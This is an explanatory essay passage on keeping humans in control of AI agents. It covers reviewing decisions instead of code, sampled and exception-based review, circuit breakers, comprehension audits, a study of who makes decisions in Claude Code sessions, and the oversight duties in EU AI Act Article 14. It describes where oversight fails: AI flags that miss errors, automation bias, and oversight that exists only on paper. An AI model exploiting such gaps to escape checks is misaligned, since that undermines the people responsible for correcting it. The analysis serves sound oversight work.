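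Gholinejad would have people review the decisions and agreements that the code must respect, such as how often to retry a card payment or which team owns a piece of data. These are short, change slowly and are far fewer than the code changes. Software then checks every code change against these decisions and agreements.

The weak point is that the records go out of date. Gholinejad models an agent that makes *r* changes a day, each of which relies on *k* recorded facts. Each fact has a chance *s* of being stale, meaning that its source has changed since anyone last verified it. People review a share *ρ* of the changes and catch a problem with probability *d*. The number of changes that rest on a stale fact and get through is

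*r* × [1 − (1 − *s*)*ᵏ*] × (1 − *ρd*).

The table covers the ten reviewers, who can read 120 of 1,000 changes a day. It uses Gholinejad's illustrative values of five facts per change and reviewers who catch 80% of problems.

| Arrangement | Changes a day that rest on a stale fact and get through |
|---|---|
| 5% of facts are stale, people read 12% of changes | 205 |
| 1% of facts are stale, people read 12% of changes | 44 |
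| 5% of facts are stale, software checks every change and catches 90% | 23 |
| 1% of facts are stale, software checks every change and catches 90% | 5 |

Keeping the records up to date does far more good than reading the code. But a change based on an outdated fact isn't always wrong, and software can't catch a change that matches an outdated record nobody has flagged.

Real records do seem to go out of date. Gholinejad looked at 452 of the most popular public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that about 49% had a file written to brief AI agents. In the typical file that named locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on how one reads the references. A missing location shows that nobody had kept the file fully up to date, though it doesn't prove that an instruction is wrong.

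This approach requires someone to write the decisions down and revise them, and part of what people want will always be missing because they haven't thought of it yet. Gholinejad has built a tool for this but reports no measurements of whether it helps.

### Reviewing samples and exceptions

People can also leave routine items to machines and check only a sample, or the cases the machines flag. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption at which hundreds or thousands of agents run and Claude starts most of them, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that Anthropic is one stage short of this and pushing towards it. They point out that neither stage includes a test of whether people understand the work.

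An AI can help reviewers find more errors by flagging the risky items. Suppose it flags 100 of the 1,000 daily items, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. The ten reviewers can check all 100 flagged items and 20 others.

The weakness is that almost all the errors the AI doesn't flag go unseen. Ten errors a day remain among the other 900 items, and the reviewers' 20 extra checks will find one every four or five working days. Without those checks, the company wouldn't know that the AI was missing a fifth of the errors, but they find so few that a manager who is short of staff will be tempted to cut them first.

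Narayanan and Kapoor add methods, taken from older fields of engineering, that don't require anyone to judge individual items. Engineers can give an AI access only to what it needs, make its actions reversible, or install a circuit breaker that stops everything when a number crosses a limit. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers for stock trading rather than asking people to approve each trade. But a breaker sometimes stops a system that was working properly, and somebody has to choose the limit before knowing what the next failure will look like.

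### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues would test the people instead of the code. In a comprehension audit, independent experts pick a piece of research or engineering, which may include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs, and question those responsible for it:

1. The auditors study the work without telling the team.
2. They call a meeting at notice too short for the team to catch up on what it doesn't understand.
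3. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains what the work does, why it has this design and how it can fail. Its members may use AI to find and display things but not to answer.
4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person has to understand each important aspect, and nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field knows too little about that.
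5. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team can explain it. Repeated failures can cost the unit its right to release anything and force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

The meeting is meant to resemble a thesis defence, and a bad result shouldn't count against anyone's career. Since the aim is to detect a general loss of understanding, a small sample can be enough. If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

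This would seem to me too good to be true if the main burden didn't fall outside the meeting. Auditors need expertise in the field and months of access to the company. More importantly, a team that must be able to explain its work can't delegate more than it has time to understand. The audits would therefore deliberately restore the human bottleneck, at least for the parts that matter most. That may be the strongest reason for an AI company in a race with others to refuse them, but it is also why someone worried about AI that builds its own successors would want them.

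A person can also understand code and still miss a mistake in it. The shop's engineer could explain every line of the retry code without ever having thought of the customer with a second card. Bodkin and colleagues have proposed the audits but have not yet reported a trial.

### Who decides what in coding sessions

People who work with coding agents have already moved much of their judgement from the code to the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files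 to change.

Sessions went better when people knew more about the task. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from experts and 5 per instruction from novices. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for the others. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must enforce counts as an expert even if they have never programmed.

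Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. This fits the idea that people contribute most by knowing what they want, and it is encouraging for anyone who hopes to have people review decisions instead of code.

The study doesn't show that the work was right, though. Verified success requires a sign such as a passed test, saved code or a satisfied user, and a satisfied user may not have noticed the log full of card numbers. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. The model also rated people's expertise partly by how precise their directions were and whether they corrected Claude, so it may have rated some people as experts because their sessions were going well. And the study leaves out sessions in which agents run without a person,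 where people presumably make fewer of the decisions.

### Control as a growing part of work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this shift to spread through the economy until a large share of human work consists of controlling AI. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs were manual. Machines have since taken over much of that work, and factory staff now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. Similarly, when AI makes a task cheap, people will move to work it doesn't do, including specifying tasks, which already takes much of the effort when people outsource software development.

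Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will drive most of the effort to control AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. But a car crash is easy to see and to blame on someone. Market pressure is much weaker on the kind of firm Catalini and colleagues describe, which skips a check because others will bear most of the damage years later. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often cut corners on safety when others bore the harm, and they want regulation where market pressure falls short.

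Their forecast also assumes that, except in a few fields such as chess, AI won't be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. That assumption looks weaker now that AI has settled mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If the same happens in other fields, people may still have the job of controlling AI, but they will find it harder to tell whether they are in control.

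If half of all jobs consisted of controlling AI, there would be far more checking capacity than there is today. The number of people would still be limited, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports the claim that human oversight will remain valuable, but not that there will be enough of it.

### A legal duty of oversight

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including ones used in hiring, credit, education and the courts. As Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, sets out, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

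- understand what the system can and can't do,
- stay alert to automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard or override that output,
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give the job to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses just listed from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

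Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. Bauer reads it as requiring that someone be able to override the system. Similarly, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system still counts as high-risk if the person added to it can't in fact overturn the result. The law therefore leaves room for samples, exceptions and circuit breakers.

But it can't create the ability it requires. A bank might have one trained officer to oversee 500 AI loan decisions a day, which leaves less than a minute for each if the officer looks at them all. The bank can show an inspector the officer's name, training certificate and override button, but the officer may still miss nearly every unfair refusal. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, notes that outsiders can observe the procedure but not the capability, which tends to fade when the system is good. In one study he cites,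 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. They were all trained for the work and free to disagree with the AI, but automation bias still accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its help.

A legal duty can make a bank pay for more capacity if the authorities test whether the bank meets it. An inspector could plant some bad loan decisions among the 500 and count how many the officer overturns. If too many got through, the bank would have to hire more officers, give them better tools or let the AI decide fewer loans.
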